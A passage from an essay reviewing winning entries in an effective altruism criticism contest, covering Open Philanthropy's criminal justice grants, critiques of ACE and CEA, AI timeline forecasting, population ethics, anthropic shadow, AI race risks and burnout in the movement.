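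The estimate for Rikers is also sensitive to the campaign's assumed chance of success. Sempere first put this at 7% to 50%, but in the comments he raised it to perhaps 20% to 70%. That change alone would lower the cost to about $470 per QALY, less than GiveDirectly's $690, so the program's best grants may have done more good per dollar than cash transfers.

The panel's main objection was that Sempere had left out second-order effects, such as the effects of imprisonment on families and communities, which it thought might be especially important in this field. Sempere had guessed that the indirect effects of malaria deaths and cash transfers were at least as large. How much this matters depends on the other inputs. The indirect benefits of reform would have to be worth about 11 times the direct ones to match cash transfers if Sempere's inputs are used, but only two thirds of the direct ones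 to match nets if the first commenter's are used.

In an appendix, Sempere roughly estimated two of the missing effects, savings to taxpayers and crimes by people released early. On average, the savings add about 0.7 QALYs to the 1.9 gained from each year of prison avoided, and new crimes subtract a little. He defined an input for how many crimes a released person commits before being caught but left it out of the formula. Including it would cancel most of the gain from the savings, but with or without it, the effect is far too small to close the gap.

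Open Philanthropy had studied the effect on crime in more detail. In its report *Reasonable Doubt*, Roodman (2017) reviewed the research and reanalyzed eight studies. He concluded that releasing more people would have about zero net effect on crime outside prison. He found that longer sentences hardly deter anyone, and that prison prevents crimes outside while people are held but tends to make them commit more after release. He valued each year of confinement avoided at $92,000, mostly from taxpayer savings and the prisoner's freedom.

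Sempere gave this review almost no weight in judging systemic reform, because the studies measured small changes over short periods. He also admitted that he didn't know the literature well. But even if Roodman was right, paying $15,000 for a $92,000 benefit is a return of about 6 to 1, far below the 100 to 1 that Open Philanthropy wanted.

A September 2022 Forum post rejected the whole approach. Its writer argued that Open Philanthropy was building a movement and should be judged by whether it changed public opinion, built lasting institutions and led people to associate reform with public safety. The writer went through 395 grants and found that more of the money went to getting people out of jail than to public safety. The recall of San Francisco's reformist district attorney, Chesa Boudin, showed the danger of this, because voters blamed him for rising crime whether or not his policies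 had caused it. The writer preferred the approach of the Pew Charitable Trusts, which had sought conservatives' support and helped pass reforms in several Republican states.

These are sensible ways to judge an unfinished campaign, and they fit the goal in Open Philanthropy's job advertisement better than QALYs do. But they don't replace Sempere's calculation, because public opinion and strong institutions matter here by making reform more likely or faster, and his model has inputs for both effects. If the writer was right that the program neglected public safety, those inputs should be lower.

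Open Philanthropy itself provided the best evidence for Sempere's first claim. In a 2020 interview, Cockburn said it had calculated that criminal justice reform was about a quarter as valuable as GiveWell's top charities, though she thought the true figure was higher. Both sides agreed that the grants did less good per dollar than GiveWell's top charities, but disagreed about whether the difference was a factor of 4 or 33.

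### Could Open Philanthropy have seen this sooner?

Open Philanthropy began to change its standard for new grants in *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* (2019). It had been asking whether a grant would do more good than giving cash to very poor people, which it valued at 100 times as much as giving the same amount to an average American. GiveWell had since found so many better programs that the relevant standard was closer to 1,000 times.

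Open Philanthropy looked at 33 of its large grants in science and US policy, worth $73 million, for which staff had made rough estimates. All 33 met the old standard, but only eight met the new one. A grant for malaria research accounted for more than half the money in those eight. Open Philanthropy also thought the estimates were probably too optimistic, partly because program officers made them for grants they already favored.

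By Sempere's count, Open Philanthropy then gave another $100 million to criminal justice reform, half the program's total. Grants jumped in late 2019, and the $50 million for Just Impact followed in 2021. He saw both the jump and the Just Impact grant as parting gifts, and thought one might have been enough.

Open Philanthropy answered that the jump in 2019 came from recording the full value of a multiyear grant in the first year, and that the program's actual budget stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021. Sempere replied that earlier grants had not committed so much money in advance, so he still wondered why that changed right after the 2019 post.

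Open Philanthropy also defended the slow exit, arguing that charities sometimes turn down money because they fear a funder will leave suddenly, and that good program officers may not take a job that might not last. It conceded that it might have earned the same trust with less money and more staff time, but said it was short of staff. For later programs on air pollution in South Asia and foreign aid policy, it announced at the outset that it expected to stay for at least five years.

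The other defense was that Just Impact might raise much more from other donors, which could make the $50 million worthwhile even if criminal justice reform was normally below the bar. Open Philanthropy estimated that such reform was a quarter as valuable as GiveWell's charities, so Just Impact would have to attract another $150 million that would otherwise have done little good to make up the difference. A commenter who had worked with Cockburn's team said that outside funders had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to the field by 2021, but didn't show how much of this the team had caused or what the donors would otherwise have funded.

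Sempere's second claim is reasonably strong for the period after 2019. Open Philanthropy had published good reasons to doubt the program and took about two more years to leave it. But it called its calculations extraordinarily rough in 2019 and listed reasons to continue, such as learning and the chance that a few big successes would justify the rest of the spending. The claim is much weaker for 2015, when GiveWell had far fewer good programs to fund and a political compromise looked close.

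### Why did the grants continue?

Sempere collected eight possible reasons for the original decision by talking to people, and called his discussion of them speculation. Open Philanthropy's staff favored three: optimistic early estimates, the value of learning, and leverage. Other people he spoke to, mostly focused on the long-term future, suspected that Open Philanthropy wanted to look less strange to outsiders or that the progressive politics of its funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had influenced the decision. Sempere suggested that the later delay came from inertia and the awkwardness of ending a bet on a particular person. He remained unsure how sincere Open Philanthropy had been.

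At least one judge thought this part of the essay was too speculative and insinuated more than the evidence justified. The objection is fair because Sempere had no internal documents, and the same grants could have come from a politically biased funder or from one that was too hopeful. Gooen guessed that some key facts were private and would remain so.

Sempere's comments about Cockburn have the least support. He thought it plausible that grants had been worse because she was less quantitative than GiveWell's staff. He took the point from Karnofsky, who had ranked it last among his reservations and called it minor. Karnofsky was more worried that he had little evidence of her strategic judgment, and he had praised her written work as analytical and clearly reasoned. The commenter who had worked with the team objected to "speculative personal attacks". Sempere replied that when people control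 millions of dollars, their strengths and weaknesses matter too much to ignore.

Open Philanthropy directly disputed Sempere's guess that its program officers, rather than the organization, would keep most of what they learned. It said that working with Cockburn had taught it a lot about funding advocacy and had led it to pay more attention to the leaders of the groups it funds. It also warned against treating it as a single mind with consistent goals, since its staff disagree and compromise, and said it would be good if this made people trust its decisions less.

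### How to catch the next mistake

Sempere suspected that anyone who had spotted the problem in 2017 would have had little reason to speak up and no good way to be heard. He wanted Open Philanthropy to offer prizes for criticism when it entered a new field, with a larger prize for criticism that changed its plans. He also wanted it to compare its causes more often and move money toward whichever would do the most good with the next dollar. He thought its policy of dividing money among different moral outlooks had become a kind of peace treaty that discouraged such comparisons.

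Sempere's most unusual proposal was to have outsiders bet real money on large questions, such as whether Open Philanthropy would come to regret entering a field. Its staff already made predictions about individual grants, but mainly to learn from them afterward. He suggested that Open Philanthropy start by letting trusted advisers bet against its own measure of success. He acknowledged that this would give the advisers a reason to want it to fail, and that prediction markets were mostly illegal in the United States at the time.

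Prizes for criticism would be the easiest of these to try. Gooen explained that people might need the encouragement because many potential critics hope for money from Open Philanthropy and are afraid of upsetting it. In this case, Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy read a harsher draft and encouraged Sempere to publish.

### Animal Charity Evaluators and CEA

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) recommends animal charities to donors. An anonymous reviewer argued that ACE was unclear about which charities it recommended and did too little to compare different types of program, so donors could miss large differences in impact. After reviewing research on campaigns for better treatment of farm animals, the reviewer concluded that ACE underrated these campaigns. The reviewer also thought ACE was trying to do too many jobs, and wanted it to do more original research and act less like a fund.

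The panel was impressed by the detail and by the reviewer's effort to work out which problems mattered most. It wasn't sure how much of the criticism was new, and it found some small errors, such as a suggestion to hand some of ACE's work to an organization that had already disbanded.

The review of CEA, also anonymous, covered its work supporting effective altruism groups and running community projects. The reviewer traced problems across many projects over several years and found that CEA had often been understaffed, rarely evaluated its work and communicated poorly with the public. The panel called the review thorough and fair but found its recommendations generic. The reviewer acknowledged that many of the problems came from an earlier, turbulent period at CEA, so it was unclear how much CEA still had to fix.

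One judge valued the review as a record people could use to hold CEA accountable if it made similar mistakes again, and said CEA's openness had done much to make the review possible. The judge added that CEA's director, Max Dalton, had acknowledged that the community benefits when people hold organizations like his to account. Another judge, who had sat on the board of a different effective altruism organization, said the criticism matched difficulties they had seen when working with CEA.

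Sempere's other winning entry was a private critique of an organization. The panel accepted that keeping it confidential might get better results from the organization, and gave Sempere a year, until October 2023, to report back or publish. The panel named neither the organization nor the subject, so outsiders can't check whether the critique changed anything unless Sempere or the organization identifies it.

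## What did the other winners argue about AI, ethics and life in the movement?

The other six winners of first and second prizes criticized ideas instead of organizations. Jennifer Lin and Toby Crisford questioned how people in the movement estimate probabilities, and Haydn Belfield warned of a mistake AI researchers might make. Lukas Gloor, Tyler Alterman and Michael Nielsen asked how much a person can be morally obliged to do.

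### When will advanced AI arrive?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when somebody would build AI powerful enough to transform the world. Her method, biological anchors, uses biology to estimate roughly how much computation it might take to produce intelligence, since nature has already done so. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Others estimate how much training a neural network about as powerful as the brain would need. The largest is all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41 operations.

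Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. She then turned computation into dates by estimating how fast computation would get cheaper, how fast training methods would get more efficient, and how much developers would spend. For example, if the training would take 10^30 operations in 2025 and the richest project could afford 10^26, the project would fall short by a factor of 10,000. If prices halve and efficiency and budgets double every two and a half years, the affordable amount grows eightfold in that time, and the project closes the gap in about 11 years, in 2036. If the training takes 10^34 operations instead, the date is 2047, so a 10,000-fold error about computation moves the forecast by only about a decade. Cotra's own middle estimate was around 2050.

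The forecast mattered to funders. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) called it the biggest influence on his own expectations, apart from his trust in other people's views. He also warned readers not to mistake its estimates of computation for an overall judgment about dates.

Lin (2022), in *A Review of the Bio Anchors Report*, made two objections. The first is that Cotra had not shown that the AI methods of the time would scale to general intelligence, however much computation they received. Lin argued that training may not find a solution even when one exists. This was a reply to people who were reassured by a theorem that a large enough feedforward network, a simple kind of neural network in which information flows in one direction, can approximate almost any function. For example, a feedforward network trained only on small sums won't learn to add larger numbers,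 although a network that can add them would be simple to describe.

A commenter complained that Lin had ignored other designs, such as networks with memory, which do much better at generating text. Lin agreed that these designs were very different and said she had not argued that they couldn't scale. She wanted to reject one argument for optimism and show how somebody might build a rigorous argument about the limits of other designs.

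Lin's second objection is that the evolutionary anchor, 10^41 operations, might not be a safe upper bound on the computation needed. This bound assumes that a developer with that much computation could copy what evolution did. To do so, the developer would first have to decide which designs to search through. If the range is too narrow, it may contain nothing that works, and if it is too broad, the search may never find a design that does. Lin argued that nobody knew how to specify a suitable range.

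The commenter thought developers could take shortcuts, such as simulating simple digital creatures and giving them challenges that reward intelligence. The commenter also found it unreasonable to demand a nearly finished design before taking the forecast seriously, and compared this to waiting for an epidemic before preparing for one.

The most useful reply came from a reader of Lin's review who thought the dispute came down to intuition. The reader estimated that Lin gave about a 50% chance that the brain has some special design that developers couldn't find even with 10^44 operations, and that Cotra would say 10%. The reader thought even 5% was generous. Raising that chance from 10% to 50% cuts every other probability in the forecast by almost half, so a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 would fall to about 28%. Cotra's calculation can't be used to determine which starting point is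 right, which supports Lin's complaint about the argument even if her number was too high.

The panel admired Lin for challenging the assumptions most likely to make the forecast misleading, and for being open about her own confusion. It objected that she concentrated on what Cotra could demonstrate and said little about how likely small extensions of existing methods were to be enough, which people still needed to know when they had to make decisions without a demonstration.

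Developers have since tested this by building much larger models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reported that public models now reach as much as 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, so the figure doesn't cover every kind of intelligence. But extending the 2022 methods has taken AI much further than most people who shared Lin's doubts would have expected.

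In August 2022, after Lin wrote the review but before he won the prize, Cotra brought her median estimate for transformative AI forward to about 2040. Her reasons included the continued success of larger models and a lower bar for what counted as transformative.

If transformative AI arrives well before 2050, Cotra's original date will have been too late, but that won't settle whether her argument was sound. Lin was right that the biological comparisons couldn't provide evidence that the methods scale. The best evidence for that came from building the models. Lin's second objection has become less urgent, because the evolutionary anchor matters mainly if ordinary methods stall. People still argue over the anchor's figure, and a later Forum draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, offers an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

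### Is it good to create happy people?

Population ethics is the study of choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Philosophers often begin with an axiology, a theory of what is valuable in itself. If happiness is valuable in itself, then creating a happy person makes the world better, other things being equal. Person-affecting views deny this on the grounds that somebody who never exists misses nothing. On these views, morality is about making people happy, not about creating more people who will be happy.

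In *Population Ethics Without Axiology*, Gloor (2022) rejected the idea of an objective axiology and argued that things are good only in relation to somebody's interests or goals. He compared creating people to making promises, an analogy he took from the philosopher Johann Frick. People should keep their promises, but this gives them no reason to make more. Similarly, if a person exists, it matters that their life goes well, but it doesn't follow that anyone should create more people.

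Gloor divided morality into two parts. Minimal morality, which he summed up as "don't be a jerk", applies to everyone and means respecting other people's interests and goals. Ambitious morality is for people who want to dedicate part of their lives to doing the most good. Gloor thought these people could reasonably disagree about what this implies for creating new people, and would have to choose an answer for themselves. He compared them to somebody who wants to be as fit as possible and must decide whether that means sprinting or running marathons.

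Under Gloor's minimal morality, a couple who could have a happy child are free not to, because declining wrongs nobody. They may also have the child, but then they must take good care of it, and they may not knowingly create somebody who will regret being born.

If the couple also want to do as much good as possible, they might imagine what possible children would ask for. One would ask for the best chance of a happy life and accept some risk of a bad one, while another would rather never exist than take that risk. Gloor argued that no objective fact determines which request should come first. The couple could favor either, or focus on helping people who already exist.

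Minimal morality limits such choices by forbidding anyone to make an existing population much larger and less happy unless enough of its members agree. But Gloor thought settlers deciding how to populate an empty galaxy could defend either a small, very happy population or a much larger one that is less happy on average.

Gloor applied his argument to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. He expected all but its strongest versions to survive. But he wanted its supporters to ask how much other people care about the distant future, and to describe the view as a commitment that many effective altruists share, not as something everyone must accept. He also saw an inconsistency in how effective altruists treat disagreement. If one person wants to live forever and another doesn't, they accept that both may be right for themselves, yet they tend to assume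 that one side of a dispute about population ethics must be wrong.

The panel called the essay an ambitious rethinking of an important field. It liked that Gloor gave effective altruism moral force without putting overwhelming pressure on people, and that his version of person-affecting views avoided some familiar problems. It also found the essay speculative and wanted to know whether his approach would give people a healthier relationship with the movement's ideas.

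A commenter pointed out that somebody can have a personal axiology, or theory of value, without believing it is objectively correct, and can value happiness even in people who want something else. Gloor agreed and said that "population ethics without an objective axiology" would have been a more accurate title. Under this narrower claim, people can still use a theory of value to guide their own altruism, but they can't say that everybody who rejects it is mistaken.

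Gloor admitted that a harder problem arises if parents create Cynthia, who has a mediocre life, when they could have created Ali, who would have had a great one. Cynthia can't complain that she would have been better off if they had chosen differently, because then she wouldn't exist. Gloor suggested that the parents had shown too little concern for new people as a group, even though they hadn't harmed Cynthia. This may be right, but it requires comparing the lives of different possible people, which is much of what an axiology was supposed to do.

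### What can survivors learn from surviving?

Anthropic shadow is the claim that survivors underestimate the risk of catastrophe because no one can observe a history in which everyone died. Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* traces the term to a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. If they are right, humanity's long survival is weaker evidence that the risk is low than it seems.

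Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, imagined a planet where each catastrophe has some chance of turning the sky permanently green. People who still see a blue sky have had fewer catastrophes than average for their planet's true rate, so it seems that they should adjust their estimates upward. But a blue sky is also more likely if catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly. If *r* is the rate of catastrophes, *n* is the number so far and *q* is the chance that each one turns the sky green, then the probability of seeing *n* catastrophes and a blue sky is:

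P(*n* given *r*) × (1 − *q*)^*n*

The second part is the same for every value of *r*, so once people have counted the catastrophes, they can't learn anything more about the rate from the color of the sky.

Crisford argued that the same reasoning applies to extinction. Suppose somebody thinks the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 50% per century, and humanity then survives ten centuries. The chance of surviving that long is about 90% if the risk is 1%, and about 0.1% if it is 50%. Anyone who started from those odds should now believe there is only about a 0.1% chance that the risk is 50%.

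Crisford used a game of Russian roulette to argue that survival counts as evidence. A defender of anthropic shadow could object that nobody can observe their own extinction, so survival is no evidence and the odds should stay even. In the game, a player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player who survives the first round must play again, with either the same gun or the other one. If survival is no evidence, the player has no reason to keep the same gun. But players who plan to keep it have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while players who plan to switch have about a 0.1% chance, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once.

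Jonas Moss, a commenter who had defended the shadow, agreed that it was incoherent to treat survival as certain when learning about the guns but not when choosing between them. He was still uneasy about reasoning as if anyone could have observed their own nonexistence, but he later disowned his original argument.

The other defense assumes that there are a great many inhabited planets, so that some observers survive even if the risk is high. It also assumes that people should think of themselves as random members of a particular group, the observers who have reached the same point in their planet's history. Since everyone in that group has survived, they learn nothing about the risk from their own survival. Crisford found this choice of group arbitrary, because the "same point" could mean 4.5 billion years after a planet formed or 100,000 years after its inhabitants began to speak. If the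 group includes observers from every period, the shadow disappears, but this leads to a different, equally disputed argument that humanity will end soon.

The panel liked how Crisford built up the reader's intuitions step by step, but doubted that the idea had affected many decisions. Later work has supported him. Thomas (2024) also argued that the shadow doesn't bias estimates of risk, and a Forum reader who had found Crisford's essay suggestive but inconclusive thought Thomas had settled the matter. Even so, surviving ten centuries is reassuring only about risks that have stayed roughly constant, and is little evidence about the risks of an unprecedented technology.

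### Racing against nobody

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years because he feared what it could do. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support work on a bomb, because Szilárd believed Germany might build one first. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) pointed out that Germany decided against a large nuclear program in June 1942, partly because it would have taken too long to affect the war. The Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German program to deter, and was the only scientist to resign over it.

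Daniel Ellsberg made a similar mistake in the late 1950s at RAND, a research organization that advised the US military. According to secret forecasts, the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate was four missiles, when the United States had about 40. Belfield thought false alarms had caused nuclear weapons to be developed perhaps a decade earlier, and missiles to be built up about five years earlier, than they otherwise would have been.

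Ellsberg and a colleague were so sure war was coming that they didn't join RAND's generous pension plan. Belfield had heard people who worry about AI say the same about their own pensions, and he saw the same urgency, long hours and sense of secret insight in both groups. He feared that people who worry about AI would one day support a crash program to build advanced AI because they wrongly believed China or another rival had started one.

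Belfield wanted them to look for solid evidence first, such as top researchers who suddenly stop publishing or large purchases of computing power. He also warned that secrecy can protect a false belief by keeping doubters away from the evidence. He reminded scientists that governments can't run such programs without them, so they can refuse to join, or leave if the reason for joining turns out to be false.

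One commenter saw hindsight bias in the essay, arguing that the danger of a Nazi bomb may have justified the project given what the scientists knew in 1939. Belfield agreed that they were arguably right to begin, but found it striking that better information didn't stop them later. Another objected that Belfield had concentrated on two cases that fit his lesson, although the United States has also made the opposite mistake. For example, it expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build an atomic bomb, when it needed four. Belfield replied that he had meant to tell a memorable cautionary tale, not to show which mistake is more common.

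The panel valued the essay for describing a concrete way in which good intentions could lead to catastrophe, but found its advice to the movement vague. Belfield's warning became relevant to policy in November 2024, when a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI with general, human-level abilities. His two cases show that a rival's ambition and talent, which Germany and the Soviet Union certainly had, are weak evidence that it has launched a crash program. They are not enough to judge whether the commission's recommendation was a mistake.

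### When everything becomes a means

Tyler Alterman helped found EA Global, the movement's main conference, and worked for CEA. In *Effective Altruism in the Garden of Ends*, Alterman (2022) described how he came to judge everything by how much good it did. He had read that $800 could save a child's life, and he could raise that much in about the time it took to watch a film, so he concluded that watching the film made him a murderer. He gave up art, old friends and his hope of becoming a father, and worked 12 to 14 hours a day.

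When Alterman began to burn out, he allowed himself some pleasures again, but only because they might make him more productive. Even while dancing, he wondered how to make it useful. This didn't restore him. He became severely depressed and couldn't work for most of 2018 to 2021. A commenter noted that Alterman also had a serious gut condition during those years. Alterman replied that it began about nine months after the burnout and made everything worse.

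He attributes this to people engaging less fully with things they value only for their results. For example, reading a favorite book to get a good grade is a different experience from reading it for pleasure. If he is right, treating friendship or art as a tool for doing good makes it less useful even for that purpose.

Alterman recovered after asking where his obligation to help came from. He found no source outside himself, and realized that he wanted to help people, just as he wanted to love and to make music. He proposed communities that would support all of these wants together, for example by both helping with child-rearing and working on global problems. He called this "fractal altruism".

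A consequentialist reader thought Alterman's original view was right, arguing that other people's experiences matter as much as one's own, so an altruist may rest and have fun only as a concession to human weakness. Alterman answered that his desire to do good had no special authority over his other desires, since both came from him. That answer works if he is right that morality has no source outside the people who care about it. But the reader's claim was about how much other people's suffering matters, and Alterman's feelings can't settle that. Another reader raised a problem for Alterman's side by pointing out that people who value other things for their own sake must accept that they may end up doing less good.

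Michael Nielsen, a scientist who admires many effective altruists but isn't one, wrote that several people had fallen into a "misery trap", making themselves unhappy by trying to do the most good they could. One used to work out what fraction of a life he could have saved with the price of his dinner. Another decided that having children would be immoral, then changed her mind when the decision made her miserable. Effective altruists usually deal with this by adding exceptions, such as a budget for ice cream. Nielsen thought that needing so many exceptions showed that something was wrong with the principle of doing the most good. The usual defense of the exceptions is that happier people do more good, but he objected that parents should care for their children whether or not it helps anyone else.

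A commenter replied that the misery trap was a real problem in the movement's early years but had mostly gone away. Many members give a fixed share of their income, often 10%, and feel free to spend the rest. Nielsen had anticipated this milder approach and approved of it, but thought it was hard to distinguish from the ordinary aim of living well and doing some good. He still credited the movement with building institutions around that aim.

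Nielsen's best-known idea is "EA judo". If a critic says that mosquito nets are a poor use of money, an effective altruist can answer that the movement wants to do the most good and would be glad of better evidence. The critic has then joined the project instead of refuting it. Nielsen thought at least half of the outside criticism he had heard could be answered this way. He considered this openness to better evidence one of the movement's most attractive features, but warned that if a movement's institutions keep falling short in similar ways, its members can treat each failure as something to improve and never ask whether the principle itself works.

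The panel praised Alterman's vivid account and its use of John Stuart Mill, the utilitarian philosopher who had a similar breakdown in the 1820s. It praised Nielsen for raising important problems that few people had discussed, and several judges adopted his phrase "EA judo". The panel also complained that neither offered a convincing alternative, which fits one panelist's guess about foundational critics. Nielsen had already conceded this, comparing himself to somebody who criticizes a diet of ice cream and chocolate without providing better food.

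The lack of an alternative makes the two essays harder to act on, but it doesn't refute their criticisms. Nielsen had already remarked that the contest seemed to be built around the movement's existing ideas, much as Mowshowitz complained. The easiest way for effective altruists to accept both essays would be to encourage more rest and friendship so that members burn out less and do more good. That would be EA judo, and it would keep the reasoning that Alterman blamed for his breakdown.
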